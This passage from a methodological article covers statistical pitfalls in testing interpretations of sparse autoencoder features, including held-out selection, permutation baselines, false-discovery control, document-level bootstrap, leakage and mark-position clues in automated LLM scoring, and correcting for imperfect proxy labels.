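Tests that use generated pictures have the opposite bias. They usually count every generated picture as positive and every control photograph as negative, even though some of the photographs may show the concept.

Suppose a neuron responds equally to all dogs. To test the descriptions "dog" and "poodle", a researcher generates 50 pictures for each and uses 1,000 control photographs, of which 50 show dogs, including two poodles. The generated poodles activate the neuron as strongly as the generated dogs do, so both descriptions have an AUC of 0.975. F1 doesn't distinguish them either if the labels come from the prompts. Both score 0.67, because the 50 dogs in the control photographs count as false positives. If someone labels the control photographs too, "dog" has an F1 of 1 and "poodle" has 0.68.

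Oikarinen and colleagues argue that such evaluations use AUC or the difference between average activations because these metrics barely change when labels are missing. Correct descriptions are therefore not unfairly penalised, but narrow ones can also pass. This fits with what Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect, that these tests favour specific concepts. If labelling the controls is impractical, researchers can estimate recall from the generated pictures and precision from labels on the real photographs that activate the neuron, then combine the two into F1.

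### The best of thousands of features

So far, the researcher has started with one feature. Many studies instead start with a concept and search the whole SAE for the feature that best matches it, which makes the lucky matches mentioned earlier likely.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 passages contain the concept, and an SAE has 16,384 features that are unrelated to it, each active on 10 random passages. On average, a feature will be active on 0.1 of the concept's passages, for an F1 of about 0.01. But around 60 of the features will be active on at least two of those passages, and one or two will be active on three or more. The best feature will therefore usually have an F1 of at least 0.3, even though it doesn't detect the concept.

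The simplest remedy is to choose the feature on one part of the data and score it on the rest, as Simon and Zou did with proteins. On 1,000 new passages, the lucky feature's expected F1 would fall back to about 0.01. Each document should stay entirely on one side of the split, because two halves of the same contract share names and phrases that a feature could match in both.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to measure their effects. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) also used separate data for selection and testing. It trained SAEs on 60% of the data, chose each feature's concept on another 20%, and used the last 20% to test whether removing the feature harmed predictions of that concept more than other predictions. It then ran the same test on control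 features that were active about as often and as strongly but had different concepts. In total, 45% of the selected features passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls, so how often and how strongly a feature is active doesn't explain the result. The test measured effects on the model's output, but matched controls would work just as well with input labels.

### Shuffled labels and random networks

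A score on new data still needs a baseline. In a 2009 experiment, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after that experiment, reports a similar result for the language model BERT with random weights. Several of the model's activation patterns had nominally significant correlations with whether film reviews were positive.

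To test for luck, a researcher can shuffle the labels and repeat the analysis. If the analysis searches for the best feature, each shuffled run must include the search as well, so that the best real score is compared with the best shuffled scores. With B shuffled runs, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

A permutation test with 99 permutations cannot give a p-value below 0.01. When labels apply to tokens, it is better to give each document the labels of another document than to shuffle labels token by token. Shuffling by token breaks up the long runs of positive labels found in real text, which makes high scores seem less likely to occur by chance than they are.

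Randomising the language model, as in the protein study described earlier, tests whether the match depends on training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews on the trained BERT and on 100 randomly initialised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Much of the information was probably available from the words alone.

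Randomising the SAE instead tests whether its training mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose the feature that best separated examples with and without a concept, then measured how accurately it predicted the concept on its own. With 73,728 features to choose from, their partly random SAEs, described earlier, reached an accuracy of 0.69, against 0.72 for fully trained ones and 0.50 for guessing. They conclude that a large dictionary will always contain some features that match a concept by chance.

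A random direction in a trained language model may pick up real information about a concept such as legal text. A feature that matches the concept by chance in this way will keep its score on new text because it does detect the concept, even though the SAE didn't have to learn it. A high score on new text can therefore support the claim that a feature detects legal text, but only an advantage over random SAEs supports the claim that training discovered the feature.

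### Testing many features at once

Some studies report every feature that passes a test, not just the best one. If 16,384 unrelated features each have a 5% chance of passing, about 819 will pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes even one false pass unlikely but requires each feature to have a p-value below about 0.000003.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Guo and colleagues used when selecting features, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features that pass. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most k × q / m, where q is the share of false discoveries they are willing to accept. All features up to that position pass. With 16,384 features and q = 0.1, the hundredth smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.0006.

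In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied another method, knockoffs, to an SAE for the language model Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar tested the 512 of its 32,768 features with the highest average activation, and gave each one an artificial copy meant to have the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the label. A classifier then used all the features and copies to predict whether film reviews were positive. A feature counted as a discovery if its weight exceeded its copy's by a large enough margin. A copy's weight exceeds its feature's only by chance, so the number of copies that do so by the same margin estimates the number of false discoveries. With a target of 10% false discoveries, 129 features passed.

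The guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions, not to these 129 features. It also depends on the artificial copies being realistic. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for features that are often exactly zero. A real but weak signal can also fail the test, so the 383 features that failed aren't necessarily noise, though Enkhbayar suggests they are. A feature that passes may still have low precision or recall, since the method tests only whether the feature helps to predict the label.

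None of these corrections is necessary when a single feature and concept are chosen in advance. The test then requires only data that was not used to write the interpretation.

### Tokens from the same document

The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes independent observations, but tokens from the same document tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose a feature is active on 2,000 tokens and 1,600 of them are in legal text, so its precision is 0.80. If the tokens were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.78 to 0.82. But suppose they come from 20 documents with 100 activating tokens each, and 16 of these documents are entirely legal text while the other four contain none. Then there are effectively only 20 observations, and the interval is about 0.62 to 0.98, ten times as wide.

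Most cases are less extreme. If each document has m activating tokens, and whether they are correct has a correlation of ρ within documents, the sample is worth as much as

number of tokens / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent tokens. With 100 tokens per document and a correlation of only 0.1, the 2,000 tokens are worth about 183, and the interval is 0.74 to 0.86.

Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by using a bootstrap over documents:

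1. Draw documents at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Add up the true positives, false positives and false negatives in the drawn documents, and calculate precision, recall and F1.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. For each metric, report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

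Resampling whole documents to estimate an interval for the score requires no new labels or model runs. To compare two features, the researcher should use the same resampled documents for both and report an interval for the difference between their scores. With only a handful of documents, the interval will usually be too narrow, and it is better to label more documents than more tokens in each. For protein features, groups of similar proteins should be kept together when resampling.

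Averages over features have the same problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* addresses it at two levels. It calculates each feature's standard error from differences between whole sequences of text, and its interval for the overall result allows for several features sharing a concept. The overall figure is 45%, with a 95% interval from 29% to 58%. Treating all 405 features as independent would have given 40% to 50%, so they estimate the figure only about as precisely as 45 independent features would.

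## How labels lose their independence

Held-out data and corrections for chance don't help if the labels share the feature's mistakes. This happens most easily in automated interpretation, where language models both write the descriptions and make the judgments used to test them.

### The automated loop

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI, where they had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2. Most versions have three steps:

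1. Run a large body of text through the network and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, some of the activating passages and ask what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a language model, the scorer, which uses it to make predictions about a set of passages. Compare these predictions with the recorded activations.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Their explainer is given 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked. Three kinds of prediction are common in the last step.

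| Test | What the scorer sees | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the description and a passage | the activation at each token |
| Detection | the description and unmarked passages | whether each passage activates the feature |
| Fuzzing | the description and passages with some tokens marked | whether the marked tokens fit the description |

Detection and fuzzing catch different errors. Suppose a feature is active on the word "court" only in legal text, but its description is "the word 'court'". The description scores well in fuzzing because the marks fall on "court" in activating passages and on other words in the other passages. Detection would expose the mistake if the test included tennis reports that use the word, since the feature is inactive there.

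The scorer's answers serve as concept labels. If the scorer decides whether an unmarked passage is legal text, its mistakes come from how it interprets "legal text", so they are nearly independent of the feature. The recorded activations are also safe, since neither language model can change them.

The explainer writes the description from the feature's activations. This is harmless in itself, because a hypothesis can come from anywhere. But the activations also determine which passages enter the test, and often where each passage starts and ends and which tokens are marked.

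### Testing on the examples that suggested the description

Passages used to write a description can't provide an independent test of it, but they can end up in the test set by accident. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that delphi, the software from Paulo and colleagues, resets its random number generator to the same seed before drawing each set of examples. As a result, the explainer has already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature. If a description fits all 10 and 60% of the other 40, it scores 0.68 instead of the 0.60 it would get on the unseen examples alone.

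This loss of independence shows up as a score that falls on new text. Splitting the data by document before giving any of it to the explainer fixes the problem.

The new passages should also include weak activations, as in Delisle and Tan's sampling plan. Paulo and colleagues drew ten test examples from each tenth of the activation distribution and found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples were less accurate for weaker activations.

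### One model as explainer and scorer

Researchers often use the same model for both jobs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), and van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash in their main set-up.

The risk is that the explainer and the scorer make the same error. Suppose a feature is active on lawsuits between private parties, and the explainer mislabels these as criminal cases and describes the feature as "criminal law". A scorer that makes the same error will apply "criminal law" to the same lawsuits, and the wrong description will get a perfect score. If a lawyer labelled the passages for criminal law, those labels would have almost no overlap with the feature's activations.

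A misunderstanding of this kind should lower the score when a different model scores the descriptions. Paulo and colleagues saw no general drop. Llama 3.1 70B (their usual explainer) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same descriptions similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores. This is only mildly reassuring, because similar distributions can hide disagreements about individual features, and the two models may share a misunderstanding.

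Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages of text. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. But raters gave the top rating when a description matched the activations, so these ratings, like those of the medical experts, are not concept labels.

### Labels from a probe on the same activations

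Suppose people have labelled 500 passages as legal text or not. A researcher could train a linear probe on the network's activations for those passages, then use it to label a million more. The new labels would not be independent of an SAE feature, because the probe and the feature take the same activations as input.

If the network represents tennis reports much like legal text because both mention courts, the probe and the feature may both respond to the tennis reports. Suppose both respond to 1,000 legal passages and 200 tennis reports. The feature's precision is then 1 against the probe's labels but 0.83 against correct labels.

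If a feature agrees with the probe more than the probe agrees with people on new passages, the probe's labels may not be independent of the feature. The simplest remedy is to train the classifier on the text itself, or on another network's activations, and to measure its errors against human labels before using it.

Probes are still useful for showing what information the activations contain, as in the chess and first-letter experiments. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) makes a related comparison between ordinary SAE features and features computed with supervision for a particular task. Such comparisons can show how much of the available information an SAE captures, which is separate from whether a feature matches the input.

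### Adjusting the labels until they agree

A language model can label the concept directly, with no information about the feature, instead of predicting activations. Its labels will depend on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts, and the feature's F1 scores vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.78 on average.

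Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much these choices matter in social science. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 language models and several prompts, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. By choosing the model and prompt, a researcher could get a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real effect, and could reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real differences.

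Even honest researchers who made a reasonable choice of model and prompt would have reached the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses with the most capable models tested, and for half with the smallest. These hypotheses were about differences between groups, so the error rates don't carry over to feature scores, but researchers who label text for a feature also have to choose a model and prompt. The risk was unrelated to how well human annotators agreed with each other, so a language model may be unreliable even for a concept that people label consistently.

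Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. They also found that 100 human labels, used alone, kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when they combined human and machine labels without a statistical correction. But small samples miss real effects, and even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of the conclusions were wrong.

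Revising a description to fit a feature's activations improves the hypothesis, and the revised description needs only a final test on new text. OpenAI raised its scores this way, by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions in light of the neurons' activations. But revising the labels to fit the feature changes the evidence, and testing on new text doesn't fix that, for the same reason it doesn't fix regular expressions tuned to activations. When this happens, the feature's score rises with each revision while the labels' agreement with people stays the same or falls.

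### Recalled findings

A language model may also have memorized the published answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what individual parts of a network do. Most of these parts were attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each part, the agent proposed hypotheses, tested them in experiments and revised them, over 4.5 rounds on average. GPT-5 then compared the agent's descriptions with those from six published analyses, and many matched.

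One of the six analyses explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this analysis without giving it any experimental results, it listed attention heads by layer and number, with their published functions. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized the analysis, so both the agent and its judge may have had the answers in advance.

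The agent's ordinary output gave little sign that Claude remembered the original paper. Claude didn't mention recognising the task, most of its descriptions didn't use the paper's terms, and some didn't match the published ones. On another task, Claude showed no sign of remembering the paper but could still guess an explanation similar to the published one.

To test whether the agent was using the experimental results or its memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with scrambled versions of them. An agent that relied only on memory would do equally well however scrambled the results were. Accuracy changed little until scrambled results made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so memory alone doesn't explain the agent's success. Its steady accuracy below that level is harder to interpret, because the agent may have been remembering the answer or still finding the pattern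 in the noisy results.

The published answers aren't always reliable either. Earlier researchers described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. In 150 new examples, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

The same risk applies to well-known SAE features, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. A quick check is to ask the model what the feature represents without showing it any activations. Testing the method on features from an unpublished SAE is safer.

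### Clues in the presentation

Judges can also pick up clues from how the examples are presented. The judge in *SAEVerbalizer* receives a description and activating passages, with brackets around the most strongly activating span, and decides whether the description covers each marked span. This is a reasonable way to filter out poor descriptions, but the judgments aren't independent labels because the brackets reveal where the feature is active.

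One symptom is that a simple rule using only the clue does as well as the judge, as with the amino acids in the Boltz-1 study. The remedy is to blind the judge to the clue, as human annotators should be, but fuzzing can't hide the marks because the scorer has to judge the marked tokens.

### A rule that ignores the description

In October 2026, Chen showed how much the marks can reveal. Most of the data came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE features and their scores. A typical fuzzing test there has 20 activating passages and five others. Each activating passage is a 17-token window centred on the strongest activation, so the ninth token is nearly always marked. In the other passages, the software picks positions to mark with a random number generator reset to the same seed each time, and they almost never include the ninth token.

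A rule can therefore answer "yes" whenever the ninth token carries a mark, without using the description or the text. On 500 randomly chosen features from an SAE for GPT-2 small, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models whose answers Neuronpedia had stored scored 0.838 on the same tests. Another rule, which used only the number of marks, scored 0.969. Activating passages had an average of 1.9 marks, and the others had 3.6.

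Chen found similar clues in other test data. The last row of this table gives correlations, and the other rows give balanced accuracy.

| Test data | What the rule uses | Rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | whether the ninth token carries a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B (12 features) | number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Tests built with delphi | whether one fixed position carries a mark | 0.978 | not tested |
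| OpenAI's simulation data, GPT-2 XL | whether the passage is among the first five | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The last rule works because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. GPT-4, the scorer in that row, didn't see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this clue.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in the non-activating passages had instead fallen at random positions, the ninth-token rule would have scored 0.880 and beaten the language models in only about half of the tests. The counting rule doesn't depend on where those marks fall.

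Chen also proved a limit on any rule that uses only the marks:

highest balanced accuracy = (1 + d) / 2

Here d is the largest difference between activating and non-activating passages in how often their marks meet some condition. If the ninth token is marked in 98% of activating passages and 2% of the others, d is at least 0.96, and a rule that uses only the marks can score 0.98. If every pattern of marks is equally common in both groups, d is 0 and no such rule can do better than guessing.

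### Whether the scorers used the clue

The language models don't seem to have relied on the ninth token. If they had followed that rule consistently, they would have scored 0.979 instead of 0.838.

Chen also checked the passages for which the rule gives the wrong answer, of which there were only 16 across 50 features for each of three language models. The models correctly rejected all five non-activating passages with a mark on the ninth token and accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages without one. They therefore rarely followed the clue, though 16 passages are too few to rule out a small influence. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, because they tended to do better on features for which the counting rule also did better (rank correlations of about 0.3).

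To remove the position clue, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in the window. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. It performed simulation, which doesn't use marks. Over 49 features, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations. When Chen shuffled the descriptions between features, the correlation fell to 0.013. A rule that predicted activity at the same position in every window scored at most 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B also used the descriptions, scoring 0.194 with the real ones and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

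About half of these windows were chosen because they activated the feature, so a scorer could get some credit just for recognising those windows. Giving every token its window's true average activation would have scored 0.166. But 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from distinguishing tokens within the same window.

Jev scored higher on Neuronpedia's passages, at 0.478 for the same features. The position clue may not be the only reason, because those passages are also shorter and more of them activate the feature. The features ranked similarly on both sets of passages, with a rank correlation of 0.732. A test planned in advance did not show that the clue had changed the ranking, but it could have missed a modest effect. When Chen tried the test on artificial rankings, it detected a distortion only when the clue's weight was at least 0.6.

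The clue is a bigger problem for scorers trained on these passages. Chen trained a small model on them to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without descriptions still scored 0.438, so most of what the first model learned did not depend on the descriptions. On the web-text windows, the first model's score fell to 0.193.

Chen recommends cutting windows at random positions and copying the marks for each non-activating passage from a random activating one. The second remedy follows from the formula, but Chen did not build a test that uses it.

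New windows can also introduce errors. Some SAEs are trained on text that begins with a special start token. When Chen recomputed the activations on Neuronpedia's passages, their median correlation with the published values was 0.978 with this token and 0.082 without it.

### What automated scoring can reject

The main argument for automated scoring is cost. Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that scoring 100,000 features by detection with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588, about what crowd workers would have charged to label one image dataset for a single neuron. Independent labels for every feature in a large SAE are too expensive, so without automated scores most descriptions would go untested.

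A partly circular test can still reject bad descriptions. Reused examples, shared misunderstandings and clues in the marks mostly make a description look better than it is, so if the scorer can do the task and a description does no better than chance, the description is probably wrong. The feature may still have a clear role. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model write words about reputation, although no simple description fitted its inputs.

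Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights, then scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing. In the larger models, the trained and random versions had similar scores, so fuzzing didn't distinguish between them. It can still rule out features that don't track particular tokens. In a control where the input for each token was replaced with new random numbers every time the token appeared, which made such tracking impossible, scores fell close to chance.

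The test therefore rejected descriptions of features that had no pattern to describe. Features from random networks do have a pattern because they are often active on only one or a few tokens, so a description that names those tokens deserves a high score. But that score is not evidence that the network learned anything, as was also true for the amino-acid features of the shuffled protein model.

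### Controls for a high score

An easy control is to shuffle the descriptions so that each feature has another feature's description. If the score stays high, the scorer isn't using the descriptions. Chen also recommends reporting the best score a rule can reach on the same passages without the description. A score counts as evidence for the description only if it is higher than that best score and falls sharply when the descriptions are shuffled.

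Passing the shuffling test is fairly easy, because another feature's description usually names an unrelated topic. A description as vague as "legal text" could pass for a feature that responds only to tax law. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* proposes a harder test that compares each feature with the features most similar to it:

1. Find the features that tend to be active on the same texts as the feature under test.
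2. For each of these neighbours, choose one text that activates only the feature and one that activates only the neighbour.
3. Have the scorer use the description to judge which text is more likely to activate the feature.

A description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, even if it does well on ordinary detection. Many descriptions might fail this test, since 82.1% of features shared their name with at least one other in the set of human-written names where 101 features were called "plural nouns". With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes about 32 times as much work as ordinary detection, so it makes most sense for features that a study depends on. Lamsiyah and colleagues reserve their highest rating for descriptions that distinguish a feature from similar ones and hold up against hard negatives and counterexamples.

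Rewording a description without changing its meaning should leave its score about the same. Van der Ben and colleagues reworded descriptions and measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. The share was between 82% and 93% for detection and simulation, but only about a quarter for fuzzing. They advise against relying on fuzzing alone, although it agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. The two studies used different scorers and different features, which may explain part of the conflict. Until someone tests both stability under rewording and agreement with human ratings on the same features, it is safer to report detection alongside fuzzing.

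## Resolving disagreements between proxies

Labels made without reference to a feature can still be wrong, so a mismatch between a label and the feature doesn't show which is wrong. It helps to read twenty or thirty mismatches before calculating anything, because they have several possible causes, each needing a different remedy.

| Cause | Example for a "legal text" feature | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
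| Proxy error | A program misses a contract in everyday English | Correct the label |
| Feature error | The feature is active on a tennis report | Count it against the feature |
| Different unit | The labels mark whole documents, but the feature is active only on clause numbers | Score both at the same unit |
| Two concepts under one name | The labels include newspaper reports of trials, but the written rule excludes them | Split the concept and score each part |

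Most of the DNA mismatches described earlier were proxy errors, and so were many of the mismatches from missing Swiss-Prot annotations. The base64 mismatches had several causes. Problems with units and definitions should be fixed first because rereading individual tokens won't solve them. The example below assumes they have already been fixed.

### How a proxy's errors change the score

Suppose 1,300 of 1,000,000 tokens carry the concept. The feature is active on 900 of them and on 100 other tokens, so its true precision is 0.90 and its true recall is 0.69. A proxy marks 80% of the tokens that carry the concept and wrongly marks 0.05% of the rest. The proxy's errors are unrelated to the feature's.

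| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active, proxy positive | 720 | 0 | 720 |
| Feature active, proxy negative | 180 | 100 | 280 |
| Feature silent, proxy positive | 320 | 499 | 819 |
| Feature silent, proxy negative | 80 | 998,101 | 998,181 |

The researcher can see only the last column. The measured precision is 720 out of 1,000, or 0.72, and the measured recall is 720 out of 1,539, or 0.47. For a rare concept and independent errors, two rules give nearly the same numbers:

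measured precision ≈ true precision × proxy's recall = 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

measured recall ≈ true recall × proxy's precision = 0.69 × 0.68 = 0.47

As with the citation pattern, the proxy's misses lower the feature's measured precision, and its false positives lower the measured recall. Recall falls more than precision here because the concept is so rare that a third of the proxy's positives are wrong, even though it wrongly marks only one token in 2,000.

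Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect one. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derives exact formulas for the resulting error in the new test's measured accuracy. If the two tests' errors are independent, an imperfect reference never makes a useful test look better than it is. Shared errors add a second term to the formulas, which can cancel the underestimate or turn it into an overestimate.

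A researcher who has the proxy's precision and recall from an adjudicated sample can reverse the two rules. Dividing the measured precision of 0.72 by the proxy's recall of 0.80 gives the true precision of 0.90. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that a single correction may fail if the proxy's error rates vary with the input. For example, a proxy might catch nearly all formal contracts but few informal ones. If the feature is active mainly on formal contracts, the proxy's overall recall is the wrong number to divide by.

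### Adjudicating the disagreements

A more direct fix is to have blinded readers apply the written rule to the 280 tokens that only the feature picked out, mixed with tokens on which the feature and the proxy agree. The readers will find the concept on 180 of the 280, which restores precision to 900 out of 1,000, or 0.90.

Measuring recall also requires reading the 819 tokens that only the proxy marked, 320 of which turn out to contain the concept. The feature now appears to have caught 900 of 1,220 instances, a recall of 0.74. This is still too high, because the feature and the proxy both missed another 80 instances among the 998,181 tokens nobody has read.

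Random sampling is a poor way to find those 80, since a sample of 10,000 unread tokens would contain none of them about 45% of the time. A deliberately loose second proxy can narrow the search. If it marks 4,000 of the unread tokens, including 60 of the 80, reading a random 1,000 of those 4,000 would turn up about 15 instances, which gives an estimate of 60 instances and a recall of 0.70.

If the errors are independent, a simpler solution is to measure recall on only the proxy's 1,040 confirmed positives. The feature is active on 720 of these, which gives the correct recall of 0.69. The figure of 0.74 is too high because it includes the 180 instances that only the feature found but leaves out the 80 that neither found. If the proxy had found only 200 of the 400 instances that the feature missed, because both tend to miss instances in informal contracts, this method would overestimate recall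 at 720 out of 920, or 0.78.

Medical researchers call it discrepant analysis when they recheck only the disagreements, usually with a third test. The US Food and Drug Administration considers the method inappropriate for estimating a test's accuracy, and critics object that the new test helps to define the reference used to judge it. Subtil and colleagues compared it with the alternatives for a test that detects 90% of cases, using two reference tests that each detect 60%. The condition affects 10% of people, and each reference test wrongly flags 5% of those without it. These are the results from their formulas:

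| Reference | Apparent recall of the new test |
|---|---|
| Truth | 0.90 |
| One imperfect test | 0.56 |
| Positive if either imperfect test is positive | 0.49 |
| Positive only if both are positive | 0.85 |
| Discrepant analysis | 0.94 |

Discrepant analysis gives the closest estimate in this case, so the blanket objection to it is too strong. But it overestimates, which is worse than underestimating for someone trying to show that a feature works.

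Tokens on which the proxy and the feature agree also need checking, because both can make the same mistake. Suppose the proxy also marks 60 of the feature's 100 false positives, because both respond to the word "court" in tennis reports. The readers then check only the 220 tokens on which the two disagree, so the 60 shared errors are counted as correct and the adjudicated precision is 0.96 instead of 0.90. Reading a random 100 of the 780 tokens that both mark would reveal about eight errors.

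### Correcting with a random sample

Researchers can also adjudicate a random sample of tokens without first sorting them into agreements and disagreements. Suppose people read 100 of the feature's 1,000 activating tokens and find the concept on 90, of which the proxy had marked 72. The proxy missed 18 instances in the sample, so it probably missed about 180 in all, and 720 + 180 gives a precision of 0.90 again. This works however the proxy makes its mistakes, because the sample is random.

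Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, review a family of such methods, including one called prediction-powered inference. They also describe a version that gives the proxy an adjustable weight w. For precision, it amounts to

estimate = share with the concept in the sample + w × (share the proxy marks among all activating tokens − share it marks in the sample)

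With w = 1 this is the correction above, and with w = 0 the proxy has no effect. Here the estimate will typically be off by about 0.04 with w = 1, by 0.03 with w = 0, which uses the 100 adjudicated tokens alone, and by about 0.025 with a weight of about 0.36. A mediocre proxy therefore improves the estimate a little, but only if the researcher doesn't give it too much weight.

### Estimating errors without a trusted label

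If nobody can adjudicate even a small sample, latent-class models can estimate the proxies' errors from their agreement with one another. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known version in 1979. It treats the true label as a hidden variable and assumes that the proxies' errors are independent once that label is fixed.

Three yes/no proxies can produce eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 1, so only seven of them are independent. Those seven frequencies are generally enough to solve for the seven unknowns, which are the base rate and each proxy's recall and false-positive rate.

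The calculation is easy to follow in the running example because the concept is rare. Call the original proxy A, and add proxies B and C, which find 50% and 60% of the instances. Each of the three also wrongly marks 499 tokens. B and C would both wrongly mark the same token less than once in the whole text, so nearly every token that both mark carries the concept. There are 390 such tokens, and A marks 312 of them, so its recall must be about 0.80. The same reasoning gives the recall of B and of C. A and B both mark 520 tokens, which should be 0.80 × 0.50 of the total, so we can estimate that about 1,300 tokens carry the concept without anyone reading them.

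For common concepts, two proxies will often make the same mistake by chance, so a program has to solve the seven equations together. The equations also have a second solution, with "present" and "absent" swapped. To choose between the two, the researcher has to assume that at least one proxy is better than chance.

### When proxies share errors

Now suppose that B and C are language models that share a misunderstanding, and that 110 of their false positives fall on the same tokens. They now have 500 marked tokens in common, and A still marks only 312 of those. A's estimated recall falls from 0.80 to 0.62, although A hasn't changed, and the estimated number of tokens with the concept rises from 1,300 to 1,667. The seven equations still have an exact solution, so checking the fit wouldn't reveal the error.

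A fourth proxy, D, would reveal correlated errors. Four proxies supply 15 independent frequencies for nine unknowns, which leaves six checks (2^J − 2J − 2 for J proxies). If D's errors are independent, A's estimated recall is 0.80 on tokens that both B and D mark and on tokens that both C and D mark, but 0.62 on tokens that both B and C mark. The correlated errors are therefore probably between B and C.

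Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, extended this idea to large collections of proxies. They compared covariances within sets of four proxies and looked for pairs that repeatedly broke the pattern expected under independence. In a competition with more than 100 programs for detecting DNA mutations, they found groups of programs with strongly related errors, so two programs in the same group may agree closely even when both are inaccurate.

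Passing these checks doesn't prove independence. Suppose 200 of the 1,300 tokens come from contracts in everyday English, and none of the four proxies marks those tokens. If the proxies' errors on the other 1,100 are independent, all six checks will pass, and the model's estimate of how many tokens carry the concept will be only 1,100. Egami and Shin give the same warning about their own tests.

More complicated latent-class models allow for shared errors. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, tested two of them on simulated medical data. The ordinary model, which assumes independence, did badly for most kinds of dependence. One of the alternatives did better overall, but the other, which is more widely used, was sometimes worse than the ordinary model. Subtil and colleagues also cite a finding by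 Albert and Dodd that models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit the same data equally well and still give different accuracies. When that happens, only a trusted sample can be used to determine which accuracies are right.

Shared errors are a serious concern when the proxies are language models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on four sets of numerical estimation questions. Errors were correlated between models at 0.37 to 0.60, and the correlations were not clearly higher within model families than across them. Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families, but that may not help much if this result also holds for yes/no labels. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three model annotators, two of which share training data and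 prompts. A method that assumed independence chose the wrong label even though it used the correct accuracy for each annotator.

Human annotators share errors too. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) points out that annotators' errors are independent only if they come from slips and inattention rather than from biases related to the text. A precise written rule therefore reduces errors and makes the remaining ones more like random slips. Using different kinds of proxy, such as a program, a database and blinded annotators, is probably safer than using three language models.

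### Why the feature can't be one of the proxies

When only two proxies are available, using the feature as the third would let the model estimate the feature's recall directly. But this requires assuming that the feature's errors are independent of the proxies' errors, which is one of the things the test is supposed to establish.

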